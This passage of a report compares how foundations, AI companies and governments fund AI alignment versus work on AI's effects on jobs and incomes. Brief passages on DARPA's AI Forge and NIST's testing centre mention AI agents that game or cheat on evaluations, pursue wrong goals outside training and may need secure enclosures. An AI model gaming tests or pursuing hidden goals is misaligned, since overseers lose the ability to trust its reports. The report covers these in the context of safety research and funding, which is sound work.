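| Policy analysis and joint research | Council on Foreign Relations; Partnership on AI | $1.0m |
| Shared prosperity | TechEquity | $0.5m |
| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $0.5m |
| Higher education | Student Defense | $0.5m |
| Art and memory | Kinfolk Tech | $0.5m |
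| Total | | $8.0m |

None of these grants is for alignment. Partnership on AI comes closest, since it brings companies, academics and campaigners together for research, but its stated purpose is "positive outcomes for people and society" in general.

Little of the money is for jobs or incomes either. TechEquity's grant, about 6 percent of the total, is the only one mainly about who gains economically. The AI Now Institute's covers labour along with climate and government. Humanity AI spent its first money mostly on the distribution of power, meaning who makes decisions about AI. AI Civics, the largest grant by far, is for exploring how communities can have a voice in directing AI, starting with meetings in public libraries.

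The MacArthur Foundation's own aligned grants follow a similar pattern. The foundation announced eight "representative" grants totaling $10 million, including $1 million for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to convene people and measure AI's effects on the economy and workforce. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center received money from both MacArthur and the pooled fund. The AI Now Institute's two grants total $2.5 million.

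### What security means

Coefficient Giving lists security alongside technical AI safety as part of its work on catastrophic risk. Humanity AI uses the word more broadly. At the launch, the MacArthur Foundation gave examples ranging "from driverless cars to automated decisions about credit and lending", and the proposed remedy was to hold those who build and deploy AI to the highest standards. Humanity AI's definition of security therefore includes harms such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a loan.

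The word has a second meaning in MacArthur's grants. The AI Now Institute's $2 million is for work on "national security and AI", a subject that can include military use of AI or the claim that America must outbuild China. MacArthur's launch text also mentions public worry about AI's risks to national security. Neither meaning rules out alignment, since a driverless car that fails to stop for pedestrians isn't doing what its passengers intend. But MacArthur's description of the area doesn't mention loss of human control, and its examples are closer to consumer protection.

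Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes security and democracy, two of the funder's five areas, and offers $10 million for projects in the other three. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years. Applications were open from 10 September to 21 October. Humanity AI (2026) said it wanted applicants who hadn't thought of themselves as having a role in shaping AI, and its executive director, Beth Goldberg, hoped they would show what a better future looks like "with AI or without it".

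One example in Humanity AI's call, "audit approaches that ensure AI systems work as intended", is very close to this report's definition of alignment. An alignment researcher could join a group of teachers to check whether a tutoring system does what the teachers ask of it. The teachers would have to define the goals and drive the work, because the call is for projects led by the people AI affects and excludes projects that are mainly research.

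That exclusion would also rule out the economists. Their subject fits the labour area, but they want twice the maximum grant for a study that no community is leading. They could try to become junior partners in a union's project, helping the union track job losses among its members and campaign on the results. The obstacles here are their method and the fact that economists would be in charge, rather than their subject, as at Project Tailwind.

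### Packard and the safety dialogues

The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, also pays for work that a funder focused on existential risk could easily support. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together to work on reducing risks from AI. Participants have warned in joint statements that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

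Packard filed the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A researcher sorting by programme would have counted the second as a democracy grant, though both funded the same dialogues. Both belong under safety by their stated purpose. They pay for scientific diplomacy rather than alignment research, but they address a danger that some in the public-accountability branch think distracts from present harms.

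The grants are small, and the second was half the size of the first. Packard doesn't say whether it counts either grant towards Humanity AI's $500 million. Still, the grants are good evidence that a foundation can join a coalition focused on corporate power without dismissing concerns about catastrophe.

### Anthropic's research fund

In June 2026, alongside proposals for government policy, Anthropic announced what Huamani reported as an "initial" $200 million for research on AI and the economy. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) followed in July with five priorities:

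1. AI in the workplace, including experiments that compare systems workers helped design with systems managers imposed.
2. Moves between jobs, including retraining, apprenticeships and a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands its help for job seekers.
3. Income support, including reforms to unemployment insurance, wage insurance and long trials of an unconditional income.
4. Workers' stakes in growth, including capital accounts, dividends from AI companies and the taxes that might pay for them.
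5. Public investment, including guaranteed jobs and paid work in schools, libraries and parks.

The agenda is mostly about distribution and includes ideas from people who otherwise disagree. One possible project would compare taxes on profits, capital gains and computing. Anthropic also mentions the token tax that *Position* proposes. Trials of an unconditional income would measure recipients' civic participation as well as their spending and work.

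Such a trial could show whether 500 people vote more often when they receive a monthly payment, but not whether a government stops listening to citizens who no longer pay taxes, which is the worry Kulveit and colleagues raise about basic income. Almost everyone around those 500 people would still be working and paying taxes. For the same reason, a small trial would reveal little about rents, which might rise if a whole city received the money and built no new homes.

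Anthropic expects most projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million, and it won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At that size, $200 million would fund about seven to 40 projects. The trials it wants are expensive. Paying 500 people $1,500 a month for three years costs $27 million, not including research staff. Larger groups make it easier to detect modest effects, such as a slightly higher chance of finding work.

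Anthropic had previously offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for research to be finished within six months. It says it learned from that programme how hard it is to manage many small grants. The new fund is open to universities, research institutes and nonprofits with a record of running large field experiments. Individuals can lead a project for their institution but can't apply on their own behalf.

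The economists are proposing almost exactly what the funder wants, since wage insurance is on its list. If a university employs them, their main difficulty is that their $2 million request is above the funder's minimum but well below its usual range. They might do better to ask for $6 million and run the trial in three states.

An economist's $300,000 research project would be too small for Anthropic and, without community leadership, ineligible for Humanity AI's call. Another organisation might fund such projects by taking a large grant from Anthropic and dividing it up, since Anthropic is interested in partners that could expand a programme of small pilots.

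The five priorities also leave out the market power of AI companies, which the AI Now Institute considers the main problem. Anthropic is willing to test ways for the public to own part of AI's growth, but it doesn't propose research on breaking up the largest developers or limiting their control of data and computing.

### Safety inside the company, labour outside it

Anthropic's later announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), shows a company deciding which kinds of work need charitable money. The company's planned Public Benefit Fund would start with 5 percent of shares, and the board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

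Anthropic will keep research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in the company, along with applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions. It explains that this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for giving that is harder to do as a business, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations". Anthropic gives the example of AI's impact on the labour market, where it says "bolder approaches may be needed" than its $200 million for research.

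The division of funding depends on who has a reason to pay, so it doesn't show that Anthropic now ranks workers above safety. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so sales can support a good deal of safety research. But customers won't pay to support people the model has replaced. An accelerationist could accept the point about safety research, because it treats much of safety as something the market rewards.

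By Anthropic's logic, however, safety work should also be eligible for the fund if it has no commercial value to the company or would cost it money. A study might find that a profitable model is too dangerous to sell, for example, or an independent laboratory might test a rival's systems more usefully than its own staff could. The fund could support such work because it is free to give to nonprofits, but Anthropic doesn't mention the possibility. Anthropic does rule out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so they can't pay to lobby for either a ban on superintelligence or a universal basic income.

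Direct payments would require enormous sums. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, calculated that 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth $100 billion if the company went public at a value of $2 trillion. Divided among roughly 170 million American workers, that would be a single payment of about $590 each. The same money could do far more for a smaller group, such as workers in one occupation that AI had largely automated. Olson notes that Anthropic hasn't said whether it would pay affected workers directly or what else the bolder approaches might be.

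### The OpenAI Foundation's separate programmes

The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund both alignment and economic support, so it is a useful case for seeing where one funder draws the line between them. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, recalls in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing bodies and building codes.

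The resilience programme begins with biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The model safety area includes alignment research and independent testing. Economic effects appear only in a footnote, where Zaremba explains that they get a separate programme because the economic transition is so large.

The foundation has pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and health research in the years ahead. Some of that money may be available to support workers if economic work counts as resilience, but not if the separate economic programme has its own budget. Zaremba doesn't make clear which is the case.

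The economic programme starts with $250 million. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba divide the programme into measuring economic change, helping workers and communities through disruption, and designing lasting ways to share the gains. They want to know whether AI's value goes to workers, company profits, consumers, governments or owners of capital. They also want to test wage insurance, public wealth funds and taxes that adjust automatically when labour's share of income falls. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that a falling share would weaken workers' bargaining power while GDP showed little sign of the problem.

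The economists' plan fits the first two parts of this programme well. But the announcement invited ideas without opening a call for proposals, and Siddarth and Zaremba expected to present the first initiatives later in 2026. The $250 million will pay for "direct work" as well as outside grants, so applicants may not receive all of it.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has awarded

The foundation has a clearer record of giving to community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants in December 2025 to 208 of nearly 3,000 applicants, an average of about $195,000 each. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that applicants had to propose projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, although winners could spend the money as they liked. Under the sorting rule, these grants are general support, so it would be wrong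 to count all $40.5 million as help for workers.

A second group of grants, worth $9.5 million, went to organisations using AI in healthcare and to an institute that trains local journalists. One recipient, Dollar For, helps low-income patients get their medical bills forgiven and hopes AI will let it cancel $1 billion in debt. That could do a lot for people who are short of money for any reason, but it isn't a response to AI taking their jobs. Humanity AI's call, by contrast, excludes projects that mainly promote the use of particular AI tools. Both funders say they want communities to shape AI, but the OpenAI Foundation is much keener for them to use it.

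The OpenAI Foundation promised the People-First AI Fund another $50 million for 2026. Its *Committing to communities* invited applications until 15 July and extended eligibility to some organisations that regrant money.

Much less is on record about the grants for AI resilience. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of them. When Manifund checked on 1 November, the foundation still hadn't published a list, so outsiders couldn't tell how much was for model safety and how much for biological threats, cybersecurity or young people. The foundation's overall figures for commitments, approved agreements and payments don't show this split either, because they cover every programme, including health.

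An outside estimate by Manifund puts the foundation's 2026 giving to AI safety at $250 million. This is separate from the $250 million promised for economic futures. OpenAI, the company, also makes grants under a similar name and on similar subjects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience, which don't belong in the foundation's total.

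### Annual budgets, long pledges and shares

The next table shows how far each programme had got at its latest announcement or outside check.

| Programme | Amount announced | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500m | Five years | $8m in pooled grants and $10m in MacArthur grants announced; applications for another $10m closed in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's research fund | $200m | None given | Inviting proposals in July 2026 |
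| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares | None given | Awaiting stockholders' approval in October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | $250m | None given | First initiatives due later in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $100m | Two rounds | $50m awarded; applications for the rest closed in July 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130m | None given | Grants nearly final in June 2026; no list by November |

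The two programmes devoted to AI's economic effects, Anthropic's research fund and the OpenAI Foundation's economic futures programme, total $450 million. If the funders spend it over three years, that is $150 million a year, equal to 15 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Over five years, it would be 9 percent. Humanity AI would add $20 million a year if its members divided their money equally among its five issue areas, though nothing in its first grants suggests they will.

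Coefficient Giving is therefore right that others will pay for work on jobs, and Gina Raimondo's retraining nonprofit is further evidence of this. But research on jobs depends heavily on donors whose money comes from AI companies. The independent foundations in Humanity AI have so far put more money into public accountability than into jobs.

They have also moved more slowly. Humanity AI took about seven months from its launch to make its first pooled grants. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to approve its grant to Resolution, which was 20 times the size of all those first grants combined. Humanity AI's ten foundations have to agree with one another and hire a shared staff, and an open call lets in people grantmakers don't already know. Both are good reasons for taking longer, but a grant that arrives months after a worker loses a job comes too late to help.

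Research on income support takes longer to produce results. A three-year trial that starts in 2027 will end in 2030. If AI replaces workers as quickly as some of its developers expect, governments will have to choose policies before the results are in. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by asking grantees to publish what they learn at key milestones, because it thinks early findings can be more useful than a final answer that comes late.

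All these sums would be small compared with the AI companies' shares, if the shares hold their value. Olson estimates the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion and Anthropic's planned 5 percent at $100 billion. The first estimate implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, while the second is based on Anthropic reaching $2 trillion. If each company were worth $1 trillion, the OpenAI Foundation would have $260 billion and Anthropic's fund $50 billion.

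Both stakes are pools of assets, not annual budgets. Giving away 1 percent of a $100 billion fund each year would match Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for AI safety. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, but Anthropic has chosen a limited liability company, which has no such minimum. The fund could spend quickly in a jobs crisis, but it could also spend very little for a decade.

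Even if Anthropic's own fund concentrates on workers, its co-founders and employees could give their personal money to alignment. According to Olson, the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and about half of the company's employees take part in a programme that matches their donations. Many of these donors have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good and has long supported work on existential risk.

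The OpenAI Foundation has said more about what it will fund than when. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it hasn't said how fast it will grant the $25 billion it pledged for health and AI resilience. The foundation has set aside $250 million for jobs and incomes, which may be separate from that pledge and equals 1% of it.

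## Government grants for security, science and competitiveness

The economists who want $2 million to track AI job losses could also ask a government. Governments spend far more on research than foundations do, but few officials have to compare wage insurance with alignment. A president or minister sets a goal, the budget funds some version of it, and an agency turns that into research topics in a call for proposals.

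AI Forge, an American programme to make AI reliable enough for national security, began with one sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In it, the White House told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research arm, to work with two civilian bodies on interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within limits that people set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working when someone attacks it).

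In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the 15 research challenges the participants agreed on. DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute, but allowed only one reply from each. In its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the University of Colorado Boulder therefore asked its researchers to describe their relevant work and told them not to respond individually.

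Nearly 130 replies came in. Researchers could propose their own methods and choose among the challenges, but the White House had set the three subjects almost a year earlier.

### Alignment as a military problem

DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is essentially what others call alignment. One of its challenges concerns systems that behave well in training but pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Another is to design secure enclosures for AI agents, assuming the agents may not be trustworthy. DARPA also warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and game it.

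A supporter of the existential-risk agenda would recognise most of this list. The military context mainly affects how researchers must do the work. They have to show results on benchmarks relevant to military or intelligence missions, and an agent that handles secret documents must not leak them from one classification level to another.

DARPA justifies the spending by arguing that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. Marge (2026), who manages the programme, writes in *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically". His argument is strong for classified systems, which have few buyers and unusual requirements, but weaker for an office agent that ignores instructions, because ordinary customers want that fixed too.

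The programme also has an accelerationist purpose. DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, suggests that the research could help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. An official who fears losing control of AI and one who wants America to dominate it could both approve the same grant.

In Marge's slides, AI companies sit on the programme's scientific advisory board and supply computing and access to their models, while DARPA leads the governing council with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Few universities could afford this computing and model access on their own. But companies that help define the challenges have little reason to suggest research on whether they hold too much power, which the AI Now Institute would want to study.

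The programme's second list of challenges has four headings instead of three. The fourth is AI assurance, according to GovSignals, which hosts the programme's online portal. Much of this heading regroups topics from the first list, which had put the checking of AI's scientific results under the interpretability heading and the evidence needed before a mission under the control heading. A clearer change is that keeping control of automated research and development is now a separate challenge. In the first list it was an example within the challenge on secure enclosures.

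DARPA's programme page gives no total budget. Marge's letter to universities, reprinted in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, offers $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" per project for up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards at a time. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

The US government had already funded similar research without a military justification. In 2023 NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with support from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two years, and NSF announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million, that autumn. NSF asked researchers for ways to establish with high confidence that a machine-learning system would be safe, including in conditions its designers hadn't foreseen.

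A mathematician who had worked on such guarantees for NSF could continue that work in AI Forge, unless they refused to work for the military. The technical problem is almost the same in both cases.

### The American institute's three names

AI Forge's other civilian partner is the government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) told its staff that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "industry's primary point of contact" in the government.

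TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. This change of vocabulary across the government gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The institute's mandate changed with its first renaming. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The second renaming seems to have changed little but the wording. SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, put guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems first in its 2025 list of CAISI's duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super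 Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same duty first, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI's mandate combines parts of two agendas. Its duties include testing for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, which people in the catastrophic-risk branch of the governance agenda would want. They also include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which accelerationists would welcome. The duties listed on NIST's page don't mention jobs or discrimination.

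The centre's mandate doesn't mention loss of control either, but the centre still works on it. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is not what their developers intended. NIST also lists new guidance on preparing for incidents while companies train and test their systems.

The centre may be losing some of its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited those two men six months earlier to help run the centre. The move could give the centre's testers more influence over policy, or leave the centre with fewer experienced people. A House Science Committee draft bill (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation"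 by law, which would make its mandate harder for a commerce secretary to rewrite.

The new vocabulary also makes grants harder to count. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department told staff to use "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged. Other agencies have also adopted the term. A search of federal awards for "artificial intelligence" could therefore show a drop after September 2026 caused by the change in wording rather than a change in spending.

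### Security and alignment in Britain

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech.

The institute's funding for alignment research has grown. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for such research, with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

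In October 2024, the institute's main grant call under its old name invited proposals on "systemic" safety, meaning what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other parts of society come to depend on AI. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, with larger ones planned. This topic is closer than most alignment research to Kulveit and colleagues' concern about how AI affects institutions even when every system works as intended.

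The table compares the two periods by topic.

| Topic | As the Safety Institute | As the Security Institute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and human control | Research by its own staff | Alignment Project, over £27m | Grew |
| AI in hospitals, energy grids and other systems | Opened the call for proposals | 20 awards worth about £4m | Stayed |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Safety risks | Security risks | Relabelled |
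| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Less prominent | Named priorities | Rose |
| Misinformation and speech | Misinformation among the examples in the 2024 call | Freedom of speech outside its focus | Narrowed |

The UK AI Security Institute still uses the word "safety" in describing its funding. Its *Grants* invites work on "AI security and safety", and the systemic grants kept their original title.

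The UK government gave different reasons for funding alignment research at the launch and in the call for proposals. At the launch, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, people's lack of trust in it, and would keep Britain competitive. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, described AI systems that "remain under human control at every step". The fund could therefore appeal both to people who cared only about economic growth and to people who feared extinction.

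Only some of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences among the backers, along with public bodies in Canada and Australia. Manifund found no published breakdown by funder. Counting the whole fund as British government spending would overstate that spending, and adding it to a total for philanthropy would count some money twice.

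The project's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and average about £450,000 if 60 projects shared £27 million. A grant of that size suits a university team better than a new research organisation. At the exchange rate Transformer used, the fund is about $36 million, less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also backs the Alignment Project, launched a larger programme of its own in 2024. The £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, aims to find out whether mathematical proof can make powerful AI safe to use. Engineers would write a mathematical model of an electricity grid, for example, and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that its plan met the requirements. A simpler program, called a gatekeeper, would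 check the proof before anyone acted on the plan.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model of the world it is based on. If the engineers left out the effect of a heatwave on the power lines, the grid could fail even if the proof was flawless. The approach is therefore more promising for a grid, which engineers can already model well, than for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about any subject.

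Ministers don't control every public grant to the same degree. Parliament gave ARIA unusual freedom, and its programme directors choose their own subjects. The Safeguarded AI programme reflects its founding director's view of AI risk more than ministers' stated priorities.

The European Union has addressed similar subjects through regulation. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models, issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing these models. The tender covered loss of control as well as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It pays for technical work that a regulator needs, so it would not appear in a list of research grants.

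### The Genesis Mission

The US government has a much larger programme for using AI to speed up science, called the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it with the aim of doubling America's scientific productivity. It is close to the accelerationist and abundance agendas because it is based on the idea that discovery is too slow and that AI can fix this.

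The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 selected projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a $60 million project to use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear reactors, with people still involved in the decisions. The project aims to halve development times and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

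The Department of Energy made 12 more large awards in October, worth $159 million in total. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects to simulate a fusion device, find geothermal energy, extract rare-earth elements and design enzymes. These awards and six smaller ones brought the first year's total to 297 projects. None of the large projects that the department lists first is described as having alignment as its purpose.

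The department hasn't given a total for all 297 selections, but the estimated minimum is about $361 million. The reactor project and the 12 awards from October come to $219 million. FedScoop reported that small teams could expect at least $500,000 each, so the other 284 would add at least $142 million. The total is more than the $293 million the department first set aside, but this money is only promised, because the department can withdraw a selection while it negotiates the terms.

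Nuclear News quotes a much larger White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis, but the department's budget is a better guide to funding in a single year.

| Department of Energy spending on AI | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New office for AI and quantum computing | none | none | $1,200.0m |
| Cybersecurity and emergency response | $33.5m | $25.5m | $17.8m |
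| Everything else | $735.5m | $863.4m | $751.2m |
| Total | $769.0m | $888.9m | $1,969.0m |

These figures come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and include spending on AI tools for the department's staff. The new office would pay for supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. Excluding this office, the department's AI spending would fall by about 13 percent, so the office would account for all of the growth.

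Cybersecurity is the line in the table closest to safety work. It funds an AI testbed and defences against people who use AI to attack the energy system. The department told Congress that this work would continue at a slightly lower level than in 2025, but it requested only a little over half the 2025 amount, which is less than 1 percent of the AI total. Other lines may also include some safety work, since the Office of Science plans to fund ways to verify new AI capabilities.

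Genesis also draws on money that would have gone to science anyway. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), counts $320 million in awards to build the programme's shared computing platform, on top of the call for research projects, and finds that most of this funding comes from the department's regular budget. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the administration wants to cut the department's Office of Science by 13 percent in 2027, with deep cuts to research on the Earth and the environment. Congress may reject the cuts, but if it approves them, climate scientists could lose grants under the same budget that funds a new AI supercomputer.

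The safety programmes are much smaller. Even a generous estimate of the funding for ten AI Forge projects, $30 million, is less than a fifth of the 12 October awards. NSF's earlier safety programme planned to spend $20 million over two years, a third of the money for the reactor project alone.

Some of this gap reflects what the work costs. A mathematician studying alignment mainly needs a salary, while a team simulating a fusion reactor needs a great deal of computing, so the government could consider the two equally important and still spend far more on Genesis. But cost can't explain the whole gap, because much alignment research also needs computing. Resolution set aside part of its grant for computing, and AI Forge relies on companies to supply it.

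A single agency can also work toward both goals. NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining Genesis through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. NIST is therefore helping to speed up the use of AI in factories while its testing centre looks for ways AI could go wrong.

### Jobs research without a budget line

None of these programmes would fund the economists' study. It has nothing to do with controlling an AI agent, and it wouldn't speed up any discovery the Department of Energy wants.

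In the same AI Action Plan that led to AI Forge, the White House told the Department of Labor to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce, and asked federal statistical agencies to use data they already collected to study AI's effects on jobs. But the plan includes no dollar figure for this work. When a statistician adds a question about AI to an existing business survey, the cost is covered by the agency's salary budget and isn't listed separately.

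Spending on AI is just as hard to separate out in research grants, because the programmes also cover other subjects. NSF's programme on the Future of Work at the Human-Technology Frontier has paid for studies of AI and employment, as well as research on robots and workplace design. In Britain, the Economic and Social Research Council supports a centre on digital technology and work, which studies remote working and gig platforms as well as AI. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has about €2.3 billion for culture, democracy and social change, for which projects on AI and wages must compete with projects on museums and elections.

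None of these programmes has a separate budget for AI's effects on jobs or incomes, so there is no reliable public total for the United States, Britain or the EU to compare with Genesis or the Alignment Project. Keyword searches of award databases wouldn't produce one either. A grant on "automation and wages" might spend a tenth of its money on AI, and a Genesis project might mention the workforce only because the applicants plan to train some students.

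The spending may not be zero, but without a total, nobody is responsible for making it grow. A minister can add £10 million to the Alignment Project and announce it the same day, but would have to create a new programme before putting more money into research on AI and jobs.

### Taxes and benefits

Governments deal with distribution mainly by taxing some people and paying others. If AI replaced 10,000 American call-centre workers and each received $400 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, the maximum duration in most states, the benefits would cost $104 million. That is more than three times the generous estimate for ten AI Forge projects.

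Workers who lose their jobs to AI file the same benefit claims they would have filed if their employer had gone bankrupt, and no official has to decide that AI is a problem before they are paid. Grant databases do not include these payments, so counting only research grants understates how much a government does for these workers. The EU has gone a little further by extending a fund for workers hurt by large-scale restructuring to cover those displaced by automation.

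No existing benefit or tax would automatically pay for alignment work, so a government that wants more of it has to fund researchers, order companies to do the work or test their systems itself. A government that cared equally about alignment and jobs could reasonably put most of its research money into alignment and most of its other money into helping workers.

Not every dollar of unemployment benefit reflects concern about AI, though. Most of these schemes are decades old, and their designers assumed that people would find similar work before the payments ran out. If AI permanently lowers the demand for call-centre staff, the workers in the example will still be looking for jobs in week 27, after their payments have ended.

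## Who gets hired

A funder's view of the main problem affects which skills it hires for, and the people it hires then decide which proposals look strong. They would also judge the economists' proposal for a wage insurance trial, if it reached a foundation. On 1 November 2026, Manifund counted 119 Coefficient Giving staff working on grants, 43 of them on AI-focused teams.

A machine-learning researcher on one of those teams might spot a flawed interpretability experiment within an hour but miss that a wage insurance trial has too few participants to detect an effect. A cautious reviewer could also reject a sound trial because its quality is hard to judge. Colleagues have fewer chances to correct either mistake because a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs only one other person's approval.

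Staff at the OpenAI Foundation have less control over final decisions because they make recommendations to the board. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), every director but one also has a vote on the board of OpenAI, the company. A new grantmaker at the foundation can still influence which projects the directors hear about.

### Two adverts from one foundation

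The OpenAI Foundation looks for quite different people to run its alignment work and its economic work. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the foundation asks for at least three years' experience in AI safety and up-to-date knowledge of evaluations, interpretability, control and alignment. Candidates should rank opportunities by impact, tractability and neglectedness, "and act on the ranking".

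The second advert, the OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, is for someone to work out what the economics of transformative AI means and which policies might help. The foundation wants experience in government, industry or markets, and suggests that the new head hire a practical economist, a growth theorist and, unusually for an economics team, "a leader in gradual disempowerment".

Candidates must also take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. An economist who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did would probably be a poor fit, even if they were very good at measuring unemployment. The requirement makes sense for a lab that studies what happens if AI can do most paid work, but it also leaves the lab with fewer people inclined to question whether AI will become that capable.

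The economics job pays $300,000 to $600,000 and the safety job pays $220,000 to $300,000. The economics hire would lead a team and the safety hire would be a grantmaker, so the difference in pay doesn't show that the foundation values economics more.

### When staff time is scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on increasing its impact. Its expected $1 billion for AI safety comes to about $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI teams. If so, a vacancy can leave millions of dollars unspent even when good projects are waiting for funding.

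A shortage of staff also changes which projects a funder should support first. A funder with little money and plenty of staff time should choose the grants that do the most good per dollar, while one with plenty of money and little staff time should choose those that do the most good per hour of staff work. In the hypothetical below, the units of good are arbitrary.

| Hypothetical grant | Amount | Good per dollar | Staff hours needed | Good per staff hour |
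|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for an established safety lab | $20m | 1 | 100 | 200,000 |
| The economists' study | $2m | 3 | 80 | 75,000 |

The economists' study does three times as much good per dollar, but the renewal does almost three times as much per hour of staff time. A funder short of staff would therefore approve the renewal first. The study would match the renewal per hour only if somebody could investigate it in 30 hours, which is difficult with an unfamiliar team. The funder has already met the lab's managers and read its research, so it can approve ten times as much money for slightly more work.

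Coefficient Giving's recent grants fit this pattern. Most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Among the recent recipients, Redwood Research and Epoch AI were existing grantees. Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute were new, but their leaders had strong records. Tsimerman, for example, has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

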